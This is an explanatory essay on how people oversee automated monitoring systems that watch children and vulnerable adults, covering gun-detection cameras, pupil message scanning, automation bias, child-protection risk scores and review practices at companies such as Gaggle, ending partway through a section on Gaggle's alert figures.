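# Human oversight of automated monitoring systems that watch children or vulnerable people

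## What are these monitoring systems, and what does it mean for a person to oversee one?

A monitoring system is software that continuously analyses video, sound, sensor readings or messages about people and raises an alert when it detects a sign of danger. An alert is a notice that something may need a person's attention. Schools, nurseries, hospitals and care homes use monitoring systems to detect weapons, threats of self-harm, falls, changes in breathing and children left alone. The organisation that uses the system is called the deployer, and the one that makes it is called the vendor.

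When a system raises an alert, someone usually has the job of checking it and deciding what to do. This is commonly called human oversight, and it covers very different arrangements, from a nurse who walks down a corridor to look at a patient to a vendor's employee on another continent who has a few seconds to judge a video clip.

### The main kinds

Of these systems, software that scans what pupils write probably monitors the most children. It analyses emails, documents and web searches on school accounts and devices, and alerts school staff with the pupil's name and the words it flagged. In a 2023 survey, 88% of teachers said their school monitored pupils' online activity, according to *Written Answers to Questions for the Record* (Mote, 2025), which was submitted as evidence to a committee of the US Congress.

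Weapon-detecting cameras are mostly ordinary school cameras with new software that checks the live footage for a visible gun. One vendor, Omnilert, has its software in more than 600 American schools, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). Other products scan people at the entrance for concealed weapons.

Nursery cameras work in much the same way but raise alerts for different events. Lunero's vendor page, *AI real-time detection*, advertises alerts for falls and gaps in supervision, and WatchMeGrow offers to notify managers when a child may be alone in a classroom, hallway or playground.

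Some hospitals use vision-based monitoring on psychiatric wards, fitting bedrooms with infrared cameras that measure a patient's vital signs without contact. The cameras can also record clips of up to 15 seconds, clear or blurred. These systems have been widely used in England since at least 2018, according to *Digital contactless patient monitoring technologies in mental health in-patient services*, a guide for inspectors by England's health and care regulator, the Care Quality Commission. Newer versions use radar and show staff the patient as a stick figure or a dot.

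Fall detectors in care homes date from about the same time. The University of Alberta's *New AI-based video system helps seniors stay safe and independent* (2018) described software that classified movement in live video and alerted caregivers when someone fell. inVISION's *Smart Care Solution*, a trade-press article, describes a later product that also tracks how patients at risk of pressure ulcers are lying in bed.

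### One alert, from camera to record

In a school that runs gun-detection software on its corridor cameras, a model scores the footage and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. A reviewer checks the alert and decides whether to escalate it to a responder, and someone later files the record that closes the case. People can change something at every step, but the people who can do so are seldom the same from one step to the next.

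In a gun-detection system, the sensor is a camera, and someone chooses where to hang it and whether to run the software on its feed. A reviewer later in the process cannot correct a bad choice. When a student opened fire at a Nashville high school in January 2025, his gun never came into view of a camera running the software, the vendor told Undark. The company has since advised schools to turn on detection for every eligible camera where they can.

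The software then labels each object in a frame (a person, a dog, a possible gun) and gives it a model score for how strongly it resembles a gun. Nobody on duty can change how the software calculates the score. The vendor's engineers can do so by retraining the software, and reviewers' past decisions feed into such improvements, according to Igbonoba (2025) in *AI in School Security*.

The threshold is the score at which the software raises an alert. A low threshold will catch a half-hidden pistol but also mistake many umbrellas for pistols, while a high one raises fewer alerts but misses some pistols. The vendor or deployer who sets the threshold decides which of these errors to accept, perhaps months before the reviewer's shift begins.

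Designers decide what information an alert contains. At VOLT AI, a Maryland vendor, reviewers watch a few seconds of video from before and after the suspicious moment, and the alert gives the exact location. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, goes further in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It wants software to supply a confidence score and a clear rationale so that people can judge how much to rely on the output.

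The reviewer then judges whether the alert is real, and can confirm or dismiss it. Where the reviewer works affects how much they know about the scene. VOLT employs its own reviewers around the world, whereas Omnilert lets schools review alerts themselves. According to Igbonoba, a Texas school district received weapon alerts for a toy gun at a basketball game, a theatre prop sword and a colour guard's rifle. A remote reviewer, who has only the image, would find it harder to recognise the prop sword than a drama teacher would.

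Reviewers are also limited by what they can see. At a third vendor, ZeroEyes, staff have no live feed and their screens stay blank until the software flags a gun, a spokesperson told Undark. This protects privacy, as the company says, but it also means that reviewers who can reject a false alert cannot notice a gun the software missed. Undark also relays a claim that the whole sequence, from image to officers on their way, takes less than five seconds, which would leave the reviewer even less time to judge the image.

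Escalation means passing the alert to someone with more authority or to an outside service. The deployer's procedure determines whether the head teacher or the police are told first, and whether a reviewer who changes their mind can still cancel the response.

The responder is the person who acts, in this case a police officer and in other settings a nurse or a teacher. Responders can still correct mistakes made by everyone before them, because they can look at the child. Whether they do so calmly depends on their instructions. Juan Gilbert, a computer scientist at the University of Florida, told Undark that everybody knows a second screening follows when a walk-through metal detector sounds, but that he had "no idea" what the protocol is after a false alarm from AI detection.

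Last, someone records what happened. The Australian Department of Education's *Nation-wide Assessment of CCTV in ECEC Settings* (2025) sets out a plan for a government trial of nursery cameras in which staff using AI alerts would log accurate and false alerts by type of harm. The deployer can use such a log to change the threshold or move a camera. But the log will omit any danger that didn't set off an alert, unless staff report the incident another way.

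In other settings, fewer people handle these steps. On a ward at night, one nurse may review the alert, respond to it and write it up. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that monitor American pupils online and found that only six advertised a human review team. Where the vendor has no such team, the first person to read an alert is likely to be the school employee who must also act on it. Two of the 14 companies said that, out of hours, they would contact the police themselves "as needed".

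### Words for the mistakes

A false alarm is an alert when there was no real danger. The alert about the prop sword counts as one, even though the prop looked exactly like a sword, because no one was in danger.

A missed event is a real danger that set off no alert, or one whose alert someone wrongly dismissed. The definition covers human mistakes as well as software errors because a resident who has fallen goes without help in either case.

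The base rate is how common the real danger is among everything the system analyses. For guns in school corridors, it is tiny. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and it depends heavily on the base rate. Where real danger is very rare, even good software can produce mostly false alarms. Precision also doesn't account for missed events. A system whose only alert all year was correct would have perfect precision, however many dangers it missed.

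Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The EDPS concludes that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if that person signed it. A carer also shows this bias by taking the absence of alerts as proof that everyone is safely in bed.

### Approving, stepping in, auditing

The EDPS defines human oversight as requiring at least one person who monitors how the system operates, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. People can do this at different moments, and three roles come up often.

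An approver must give permission before any action is taken. The remote reviewer of gun alerts has this role where the police are notified only after the reviewer confirms the alert. A supervisor watches while the system acts by default, and can step in to stop it. For example, a fall detector might page the nearest carer automatically, while the nurse in charge can cancel or redirect the call. An auditor reviews records and footage afterwards.

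The difference between approving an action and stepping in to stop it matters in practice when the person is busy, tired or out of the room. If the system needs approval and the approver is absent, nothing happens and a real danger is missed. If the system acts unless a supervisor stops it, the supervisor's absence means the action goes ahead even when the alarm is false. A deployer choosing between the two therefore has to ask which outcome is worse for the particular danger. When a resident is on the floor, it is better to send someone anyway, but that may not be the right answer for sending armed police to a school.

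Auditors review footage too late to help the child in it, but they are best placed to find dangers that nobody noticed at the time, provided they look at more than the alerts. The Australian trial planned several versions of this work without AI. In one, nurseries would review samples of ordinary camera footage for about two hours a week, choosing places and times by risk. In another, footage would be stored until a regulator needed it for an investigation. Only the sampled review could find a problem that no one had yet reported.

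The EDPS puts most weight on real-time oversight, because a person can then intervene before the output takes effect. But a person assigned to oversee a system may not be able to do it effectively. The EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight, drawing on Sterz and colleagues (2024). The system must give the person a means to intervene, and the person must have the relevant information, real authority to override the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning that they are trying to reduce the risk to the people affected.

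Overseers may have authority only on paper, as an example from outside care shows. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories of support. Advisers could formally change a classification, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. A night carer with thirty residents could face similar difficulties. In a later checklist, EDPS (2026) asked for oversight in proportion to the risk, with more formal and fail-safe procedures where the stakes for individuals are high. Most of the systems described here seem to involve high stakes.

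### Overseeing the software and overseeing the child

Overseeing the software means checking whether its alerts are right, whether it is missing things and whether all its cameras still work. This is separate from overseeing the child, which means checking that the child is safe. The duty to the child came first, and buying a monitoring system does not discharge it. The Education Hub's *How we're making sure your child is safe in nursery* (2026), a UK government post for parents, reports talks with nurseries about making it more explicit in the rules that children should always be within sight or earshot of staff. For psychiatric wards, the CQC tells its inspectors that hospitals should not use bedroom sensors to cut staff numbers, and that staff should be able to show they are meeting patients' needs in person.

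In practice, one worker often has to divide their attention between overseeing the software and overseeing the children within the same minute. Suppose a nursery worker is helping a toddler eat when her tablet shows that a child may be alone in the playground. She oversees the software when she reads and judges the alert, and the child when she goes outside to look, which takes her away from the toddler. If the playground is empty, she should log a false alarm, which is also part of overseeing the software.

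They also help each other. A worker who sees a child fall and notices that no alert came has found a missed event that the software's log would never show.

Some of these systems also monitor staff. The Australian Government AI directory's entry for *Lunero Pty Ltd* describes software that detects possible breaches of national quality standards in childcare rooms and, over time, highlights gaps in training. An alert about a supervision gap concerns a staff member's work. If that person decides whether the alert was accurate, they have an obvious reason to call it false. They may then not meet the condition about fitting intentions, which is a good reason to have a second person review dismissed alerts.

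### Why children and vulnerable adults are a special case

Most shoppers, drivers and warehouse workers who are monitored by cameras and software can read a notice about the monitoring, object to it, and explain themselves when the system gets something wrong. A baby can't do any of these things, and a resident with dementia may not remember a fall that the software missed, so the error may go uncorrected.

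Consent is the first difficulty. A nursery has to rely on parents to give it, and a school may not have asked anyone. O'Daffer and colleagues note that it is unclear how far pupils and parents understand the monitoring or even know of it. For psychiatric patients, the requirements depend on their legal status. The CQC expects hospitals to follow the principles of the Mental Health Act's code of practice for detained patients and consider their views. For other patients, it expects consent or a best-interests assessment, in which others work out what would serve a person who cannot decide alone. The CQC wrote its guide because some people with experience of these wards had called the sensors unauthorised and unjustifiable surveillance.

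Some of the people these systems watch can speak for themselves. A 15-year-old can explain that a message was a joke or a song lyric, if somebody asks before acting. But being able to explain did not protect a 16-year-old near Baltimore in 2025, when police drew their guns on him and handcuffed him after software mistook a crisp packet for a weapon. *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* (Ray and Boitey, 2026) quotes him afterwards: "The first thing I was wondering was, was I about to die?"

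His case shows why "better safe than sorry" is a poor rule here. A smoke alarm set off by burnt toast annoys a household, but a false alarm from a monitoring system can harm the child it was meant to protect. Clarence Okoh, a civil rights lawyer, told Undark that a weapon alert can itself give staff or police the legal grounds for a search. On psychiatric wards, campaigners argue that the sensors can distress patients and feed their existing fears, which would make the monitoring harmful even when there are no alerts.

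Monitoring can also cause harm more slowly, though the evidence for this is weaker. Ray and Boitey report that pupils say they trust school staff less when they are monitored and are more likely to keep mental health problems to themselves. Mote cites research in which 58% of students said they held back their true thoughts online because of monitoring. These self-reports do not show how many children went without help as a result. Experts quoted by Newsday warn that privacy to express feelings matters for healthy development. Defenders of monitoring reply that a school computer is the wrong place for such self-exploration, but this reply is weaker when monitoring continues outside school hours. Of the 14 companies that O'Daffer and colleagues examined, 12 advertised round-the-clock monitoring, and five covered at least some activity on pupils' own phones.

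A missed event is still serious. Deployers buy these systems so that a suicidal message does not go unread and a resident is not left on the floor until morning. But detection helps only if someone is free to respond. Benjamin Boudreaux, an AI ethics researcher who co-wrote a report on school monitoring, told Newsday that a school without enough mental health counsellors will not improve suicide prevention by issuing more alerts.

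## How well do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Suppose that software monitors the messages of 10,000 pupils, 10 of whom are in real danger. It raises an alert for 90% of the pupils in danger (9 pupils) and, wrongly, for 1% of the other 9,990 (about 100 pupils). The school receives about 109 alerts, and only about 8% of them are correct, a figure known as the system's precision, even though the two detection rates sound good.

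A reviewer now checks the alerts before anyone acts on them, keeping 90% of the true ones and dismissing 95% of the false ones. The decimals below are averages over many schools like this one.

| | True alerts | False alarms | Precision | Pupils in danger missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 9 | 100 | 8% | 1 |
| Software and reviewer | 8.1 | 5 | 62% | 1.9 |

The reviewer has spared about 95 pupils a needless intervention. She has also nearly doubled the number of pupils in danger who are missed, because she sometimes dismisses a true alert and never sees the cases the software failed to flag. For every true alert she wrongly dismisses, she stops about 105 false alarms. That trade is worthwhile if each false alarm would have sent police to a child's home, but doubtful if it would have led only to a short conversation with a counsellor.

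### The formula, and what it assumes

The same calculation works for any monitoring system with a reviewer:

precision = (b × s × k) ÷ (b × s × k + (1 − b) × f × w)

In the formula, b is the base rate (0.001 in the example), s is the share of real dangers that the software catches (0.9), and f is the share of safe pupils it wrongly flags (0.01). The reviewer keeps a share k of the true alerts (0.9) and lets through a share w of the false ones (0.05). For the software alone, k and w are both 1. Together, the software and the reviewer miss a share 1 − s × k of real dangers, which is 19% in the example.

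Odds make it easier to see what each step contributes. Before any alert, the odds that a given pupil is in danger are 1 to 999. An alert multiplies those odds by s ÷ f, which is 90, raising them to about 1 to 11. The reviewer's confirmation multiplies them by k ÷ w, which is 18, raising them to about 1.6 to 1, or a probability of 62%.

The base rate matters as much as the quality of either check. If only one pupil in 10,000 is in danger, the same software has a precision of 0.9%, and the same reviewer raises it to just 14%. In a laboratory test where half of the messages came from pupils in danger, the software's precision would be 99%. A deployer therefore needs to ask how common the danger was in a vendor's test before applying its precision figure to a school.

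The reviewer's figures also have to describe how she performs on the alerts this software raises, which may be unusually hard cases. For example, the software may flag violent song lyrics that the reviewer doesn't recognise as lyrics either. If she lets through half of the false alarms instead of 5%, precision after review is 14%. If she lets through all of them, precision stays near 8% and the review only adds delay.

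Shared mistakes have a different effect on the pupils who really are in danger. If the reviewer would overlook only the pupil the software overlooked, she keeps all nine true alerts and the total missed stays at one. A teacher who reads pupils' work without waiting for alerts might find that tenth pupil. If she would notice nine dangers in ten and her mistakes were independent of the software's, the two together would miss 0.1 pupils on average, compared with one if she made the same mistakes as the software.

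A person and a machine can make the same mistake because the evidence misleads both, or because the person saw the machine's answer first.

### Following the machine

An experiment in mammography shows how strong that influence can be. Dratsch and colleagues, whose work is described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions from a simulated system that they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

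These readers could see the image the whole time, as the reviewer of a gun alert can, and the system's mistakes still misled them. The drop may differ in size in real clinics, where users would soon stop trusting a product that was wrong 30% of the time. But even warning users may not be enough. In work on chest X-rays cited in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians followed incorrect advice after hearing that the system was unreliable.

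People can also doubt a recommendation and accept it anyway. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot experiment in which participants, mostly nurses, judged AI advice on short written cases. They reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations than in the correct ones, but overall accepted half of the incorrect ones. The article contrasts this with a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice overall, and more on correct advice than on incorrect. Specialists seem less likely to accept incorrect advice on tasks they know well, although the mammography result suggests that expertise doesn't fully protect them.

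The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to AI as an answer becomes harder to check independently. A school counsellor can check an alert about a message by talking to the pupil, but that takes far more effort than clicking "confirm".

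People can still miss mistakes made by newer AI systems. A randomised study cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* found that doctors who used an advanced language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses even when the model was wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people who judged answers with help from an AI system that they knew was usually but not always right. It concludes that giving these people useful help is hard because they have already seen the machine's answer.

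Police use of live facial recognition is closer to a school camera than any of these, since software scans a crowd and officers check its matches. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that officers in London judged matches correct three times as often as they were. Green links the same overtrust in the software to an arrest in Detroit, where police relied solely on a match that was clearly wrong.

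Psychologists call acting on a bad alert an error of commission, and failing to act because no alert came an error of omission. In most of the experiments above, the machine gave an answer on every case and was usually right, so commission was the obvious danger. A monitoring system that looks for rare events is different. In the worked example, more than nine alerts in ten are wrong, and a reviewer soon learns that. But the absence of an alert is almost always correct, since only one of the 9,891 pupils with no alert is in danger. If staff come to rely too much on such software, they will probably do so by assuming that pupils with no alert are safe.

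*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 aviation study in which Skitka and colleagues found that people cross-checked less when automation was present. A nursery worker whose tablet shows no alerts has the same reason to check on the children less often, and reviewing the alerts would not reveal it.

### Long watches and too many alarms

People who watch for rare events tend to detect fewer of them as time passes, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Anyone reviewing nursery footage for hours faces this problem. Software that raises alerts reduces the time spent watching but doesn't eliminate it, because the reviewer still has to be ready when an image appears, even if none has appeared all afternoon.

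A deployer who tracks only precision could overlook a large rise in the number of missed pupils. Suppose that late in a shift the reviewer keeps 70% of true alerts instead of 90%, but is as good as ever at dismissing false ones. Under the formula, the number of pupils missed rises from 1.9 to 3.7, while precision falls only from 62% to 56%.

Alert fatigue means that people respond more slowly or carelessly after many false alarms. In the example, a reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 92% of the time, but would miss all nine pupils whom the software had correctly flagged. On a ward, a nurse who has answered four false alarms from the same room, each caused by a visitor's coat sliding off a chair, has good reason to finish what she's doing before she goes a fifth time.

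*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. People rely on a tool less when they repeatedly see it make the same mistake, and some still prefer human judgement even when the evidence shows that the tool is more accurate. Most of that research concerns forecasts, such as sales or students' grades, whereas most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where a right answer exists and a person could in principle find it. Monitoring involves both diagnosis, such as deciding whether an object is a gun, and judgements that are partly forecasts, such as whether a pupil's message means that she will hurt herself.

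A reviewer can accept a false alarm or dismiss a true alert, and trying to reduce one error may increase the other. If managers tell reviewers to be more sceptical, fewer false alarms will get through, but reviewers may also dismiss more true alerts.

### Evidence from child-protection hotlines

The best field evidence comes from related work at child abuse hotlines in the United States. Teachers, doctors and neighbours report suspected abuse or neglect, and call screeners decide whether to send an investigator. Some counties give the screeners a risk score. The longest-studied example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh has used since August 2016 (Allegheny County, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). It uses county records about the family's past, such as earlier reports and criminal history, to calculate a score from 1 to 20.

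The original version predicted whether someone would report the child again and whether the authorities would remove the child from home. The county later dropped the first prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, as the county's human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

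Scoring reports about children differs from monitoring a corridor by camera. Someone has already worried enough about the child to call, so real danger is far more common. Before the tool was in use, 18% of investigations led to a new case and another 19% concerned a family with an open one. The screener also has evidence that the tool lacks, above all the content of the call. She decides on every report, whatever its score, so she can act on a child whom the tool rated as safe, while a reviewer of camera alerts cannot act on a child the system missed.

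#### When the scores were wrong

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the effects of a technical fault that would have been unethical to create on purpose. For a time, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too low or too high. The researchers could later compare these with the correct scores. They analysed 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, a period that began before the tool was in use, and excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate.

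Screeners paid at least some attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but their choices then matched its scores more closely. They investigated 71% of the reports with the highest predicted risk of removal, up from 58%.

They also did not follow wrong scores blindly. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one displayed, and about 30% of the rest. Later decisions supported these choices, as investigators opened cases for more than half of the underrated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

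The results were weaker for families whose scores were too high. The tool labelled the highest-scoring reports "mandatory", and screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Screeners investigated 66% of all reports with this label and 57% of those that had it by mistake. The difference shows that they had some ability to spot the error, but they still investigated more than half of the mislabelled families, some of whom may have needed a visit for reasons outside the score.

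The study provides limited evidence about how well people catch mistakes, because the fault left most displayed scores equal or close to the correct ones. Also, a "mistake" here means a score that differed from the one the tool should have shown, and even that correct score is only a prediction.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners did well because they could still open the county's records, which held the correct information, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool gave them a number with no explanation. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have discouraged them from looking at the original records.

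As staff leave, there will eventually be no one left who has worked without the tool. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of hotline screening, less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had done the job before the tool. The newer workers were not necessarily wrong more often. But if senior workers catch faults because they rely less on the scores, a county that tested its screeners in the tool's first year would learn little about those it employs ten years later.

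#### Racial gaps

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied the same county in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. They examined how much more often the tool would have sent investigators to Black families than to white ones if it had made every decision by itself. They compared that hypothetical policy with screeners' actual decisions, and also observed and interviewed screeners at work. After the county supplied corrected data, the researchers repeated the analysis in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

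On the corrected figures, the tool alone would have selected 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children for investigation, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Screeners using the tool selected 50.2% of Black children and 43.1% of white children, a gap of 7.1 points. In interviews, screeners said they weighed the whole report and adjusted for what the tool could not take into account.

Careful correction probably doesn't explain all of the difference. The imaginary policy investigates every child with a score of 15 or more. That is 58% of children, a higher share than the screeners chose to investigate in either group. Before the tool existed, the gap in screeners' decisions was already only 7.8 points, so they may have narrowed the tool's gap largely by deciding much as they had before.

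The corrected data also reversed a result about accuracy. In the original analysis, the tool alone predicted outcomes better than screeners using the tool (51.0% to 46.5%). In the new analysis, it did slightly worse (48.4% to 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. They also doubt that the comparison is fair, since screeners are not trying to predict the same things as the tool.

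*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared real decisions before and after the tool arrived, using reports from 2010 to 2020. The racial gap in investigations narrowed by 3.3 points, from 11. The gap in removals from home within three months narrowed by about 1.7 points, or roughly half. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool, which is a reason for some caution.

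Cheng and colleagues compared screeners with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared them with their own earlier decisions, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they suggest different lessons about oversight. Rittenhouse and colleagues found most of the improvement among high-scoring reports, where county procedure makes investigation the default. There, the tool may have helped by making screeners more consistent, and more freedom to depart from it might have undone some of the gain.

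#### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran the most ambitious test, in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. The teams deciding whether to investigate could see a risk score for a randomly chosen group of households and worked as usual for the rest. The trial covered 4,681 children and about 170 workers, who met in teams of around five. Consulting the score was optional, but workers' notes show that they did so in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

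The researchers then counted later hospital visits across the state. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer injury admissions, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which narrowly met the threshold (p = 0.046). The number of children with extremely high levels of harm fell by 60%, but Grimon and Mills had not registered that comparison in advance.

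Surprisingly, the score helped teams choose better among children with similar scores. Teams did not carry out more investigations or investigate high-scoring children more often. The children they decided not to investigate went on to suffer less harm than equivalent children in the other group, and investigators found injuries on 85% more of the children they visited.

With the score available, teams wrote more often in their meeting notes about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. The score summarised the family's past and contained nothing about the current allegation, so workers knew they had to assess the allegation themselves. Grimon and Mills think the score freed workers from searching through old records. The benefit appeared almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where teams noted something unclear.

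When teams in the trial worked without the risk score, they investigated Black children with below-average scores about 60 percentage points more often than other children with similar scores. The rates were similar when teams had the score. However, only 170 children in the sample were Black, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23 children.

The trial tested whether a score helps people who were already making the decisions. It did not test whether people can oversee an algorithm, because for legal reasons no group of children had their cases decided by the score alone. Grimon and Mills estimated what the algorithm would have done by itself, using assumptions that favoured it. Under realistic assumptions, workers with the score still did better on child harm than the algorithm alone, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Relying on the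 algorithm alone would also have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without the score.

Later studies agree that a score can change decisions, but disagree on how. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a Northampton County trial with 4,752 reports in which supervisors received scores. Foster-care placements and services rose for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. These supervisors acted on high scores, whereas the Colorado teams seem to have used scores mainly to think about other things.

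*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares morning and afternoon meetings in one western US county, where a technical limit meant computers could display the risk score only in the morning. Across about 130,000 observations, displaying the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk reports but had no such effect on higher-risk ones. The effects weakened over time, so a short trial of a new system may measure habits that won't last, whether of following the machine or of checking it.

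### Does human oversight rest on an ability people lack?

Green thinks lawmakers have relied on human oversight without asking whether it works. He surveyed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, others stress that staff may use their discretion, and seven go further by requiring "meaningful" human involvement.

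Green objects that an agency can escape the restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Discretion is a stronger safeguard on paper, but Green argues that people use it badly, rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and detained more people as a result. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that when judges overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have.

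Meaningful oversight, as policy documents generally define it, requires people who can disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Green argues that the power to disagree has seldom improved decisions, and that explanations can make people trust wrong answers more. Automation bias also persists after training and after explicit instructions to check the algorithm's output. He concludes that the vast majority of research shows that people cannot perform the oversight these policies call for.

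From this he draws a second, political conclusion. A promise of human oversight makes a flawed system look safe enough to buy, and when the system fails, a junior employee who had little power over it gets the blame. This argument requires only that people catch fewer mistakes than the buyers assume.

The hotline studies count against the broad version of Green's claim about people's ability. Green mentions in half a sentence that the Allegheny screeners overrode many errors, then contrasts them with a study in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse. The screeners deserve more weight because they were professionals making real decisions, and their choices followed the correct scores more closely than the wrong ones shown on their screens. The Colorado trial is weaker evidence against Green, since it shows only that a tool can help people who already do the work.

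People seem to catch the machine's mistakes better when they have information beyond its answer and the material behind it. The Allegheny screeners had the phone call and the original records, while the radiologists had only the mammogram and a suggestion about it. Extra information cannot be the whole explanation, because bail judges also have information that the algorithm lacks, and most of them still did worse when they departed from it. Relevant experience, time and feedback probably matter too, but none of these studies varied them one at a time.

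By this standard, monitoring systems differ greatly. A nurse who gets a fall alert can walk into the room and get better evidence than the sensor provides. A counsellor can talk to a flagged pupil. A remote reviewer with a few seconds of video has little beyond the footage the software misclassified, and so is in a position closer to the radiologist's than to the call screener's.

Green's remedy can accommodate these differences. He would keep human oversight but require an agency to show evidence, before it adopts an algorithm, that its proposed form of oversight works, and then to submit that evidence to public review. Allegheny County could cite its screeners' record with the faulty scores, but a school district that wanted gun-detection cameras would have to find out how often its own reviewers let a false alarm through or dismiss a real gun.

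## What happens after software flags a child's message?

A counsellor can check an alert about a message by asking the pupil what they meant. Whether anyone asks before acting depends on who reads the message first, the time of day and, in some American states, a law requiring certain messages to go straight to the police.

Most of the public evidence concerns Gaggle, an American company whose software covers about 6 million pupils in roughly 1,500 school districts. The software flags items for the company's reviewers, and the company alerts the school only if a reviewer thinks an item may be serious.

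### From the keyboard to the school office

Gaggle's software scans what pupils write or search for on school laptops and tablets at any hour, and what they do in their school accounts on their own devices. According to *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'*, an investigation by Bryan and Lurye (2025) for the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, the software looks for signs of bullying, self-harm, suicide or violence and sends a screenshot to a Gaggle employee. If the employee confirms the concern, the company alerts the school, and it telephones school officials when the danger seems imminent. If nobody answers, which is rare, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the child.

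A competing product, Lightspeed Alert, gives its reviewers access to more information. According to Lightspeed Systems, its specialists read every flagged item, day and night, and can look through the pupil's web history, emails and chats before they choose one of four risk levels.

| Risk level | Example | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | Homework or research | Sends the school nothing |
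| Valid without likely harm | A joke about dying from a hard workout | Sends the school nothing |
| High risk | Thoughts of self-harm without a specific plan | Emails the school's contacts immediately |
| Imminent threat | A pupil writes that he has a gun in his backpack | Phones the contacts, then emails them |

This is much more context than the remote reviewer of a gun alert has, and it should help. It also means that a stranger may read a pupil's private chats and find that he was only doing his homework. The school hears nothing about the two lower levels, so if a specialist mistakes a real threat for a joke, nobody at the school has a reason to check.

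Many companies don't advertise a human review team. The most systematic count comes from a study of company websites by O'Daffer and colleagues. They searched a public purchasing database and an index of educational technology, found 169 candidates, and kept the 14 that monitored pupils online and linked alerts to named individuals. They saved each company's website content between February and June 2024. Two people independently checked it against a list of 40 features and resolved their differences by discussion. Six companies (43%) reported having a human review team. Ten (71%) said they used AI to flag pupils' activity, and the other four did not explain how their automated flagging worked.

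These are percentages of companies, so a firm with a few customers counts as much as Gaggle. They also depend on marketing copy, which can overstate or understate what a company does. The study lists Gaggle among the companies without a review team, although Gaggle advertises one and Bryan and Lurye describe its work. Counting Gaggle's team would raise the number of companies with one to seven out of 14. Lightspeed Systems cites the same two percentages as evidence that most tools produce alerts faster than schools can meaningfully review them. The study can't support that claim, because it didn't measure the number of alerts or how long people took to read them.

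In 2025 the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, one of the companies that reported no review team. A district team now manages the alerts, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025). The superintendent said the change saved about $38,700 a year. That figure compares the two contracts and presumably leaves out the hours district employees now spend reading what pupils wrote.

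### What Gaggle's 3% leaves out

Gaggle's reviewers had so far sent alerts for less than 3% of the content that its AI flagged in the 2024–25 school year, according to McIntosh-Goldman (2025) in *Unlocking Student Safety*, a post on the company's website. She describes this as 40 times fewer alerts than monitoring by AI alone would produce.

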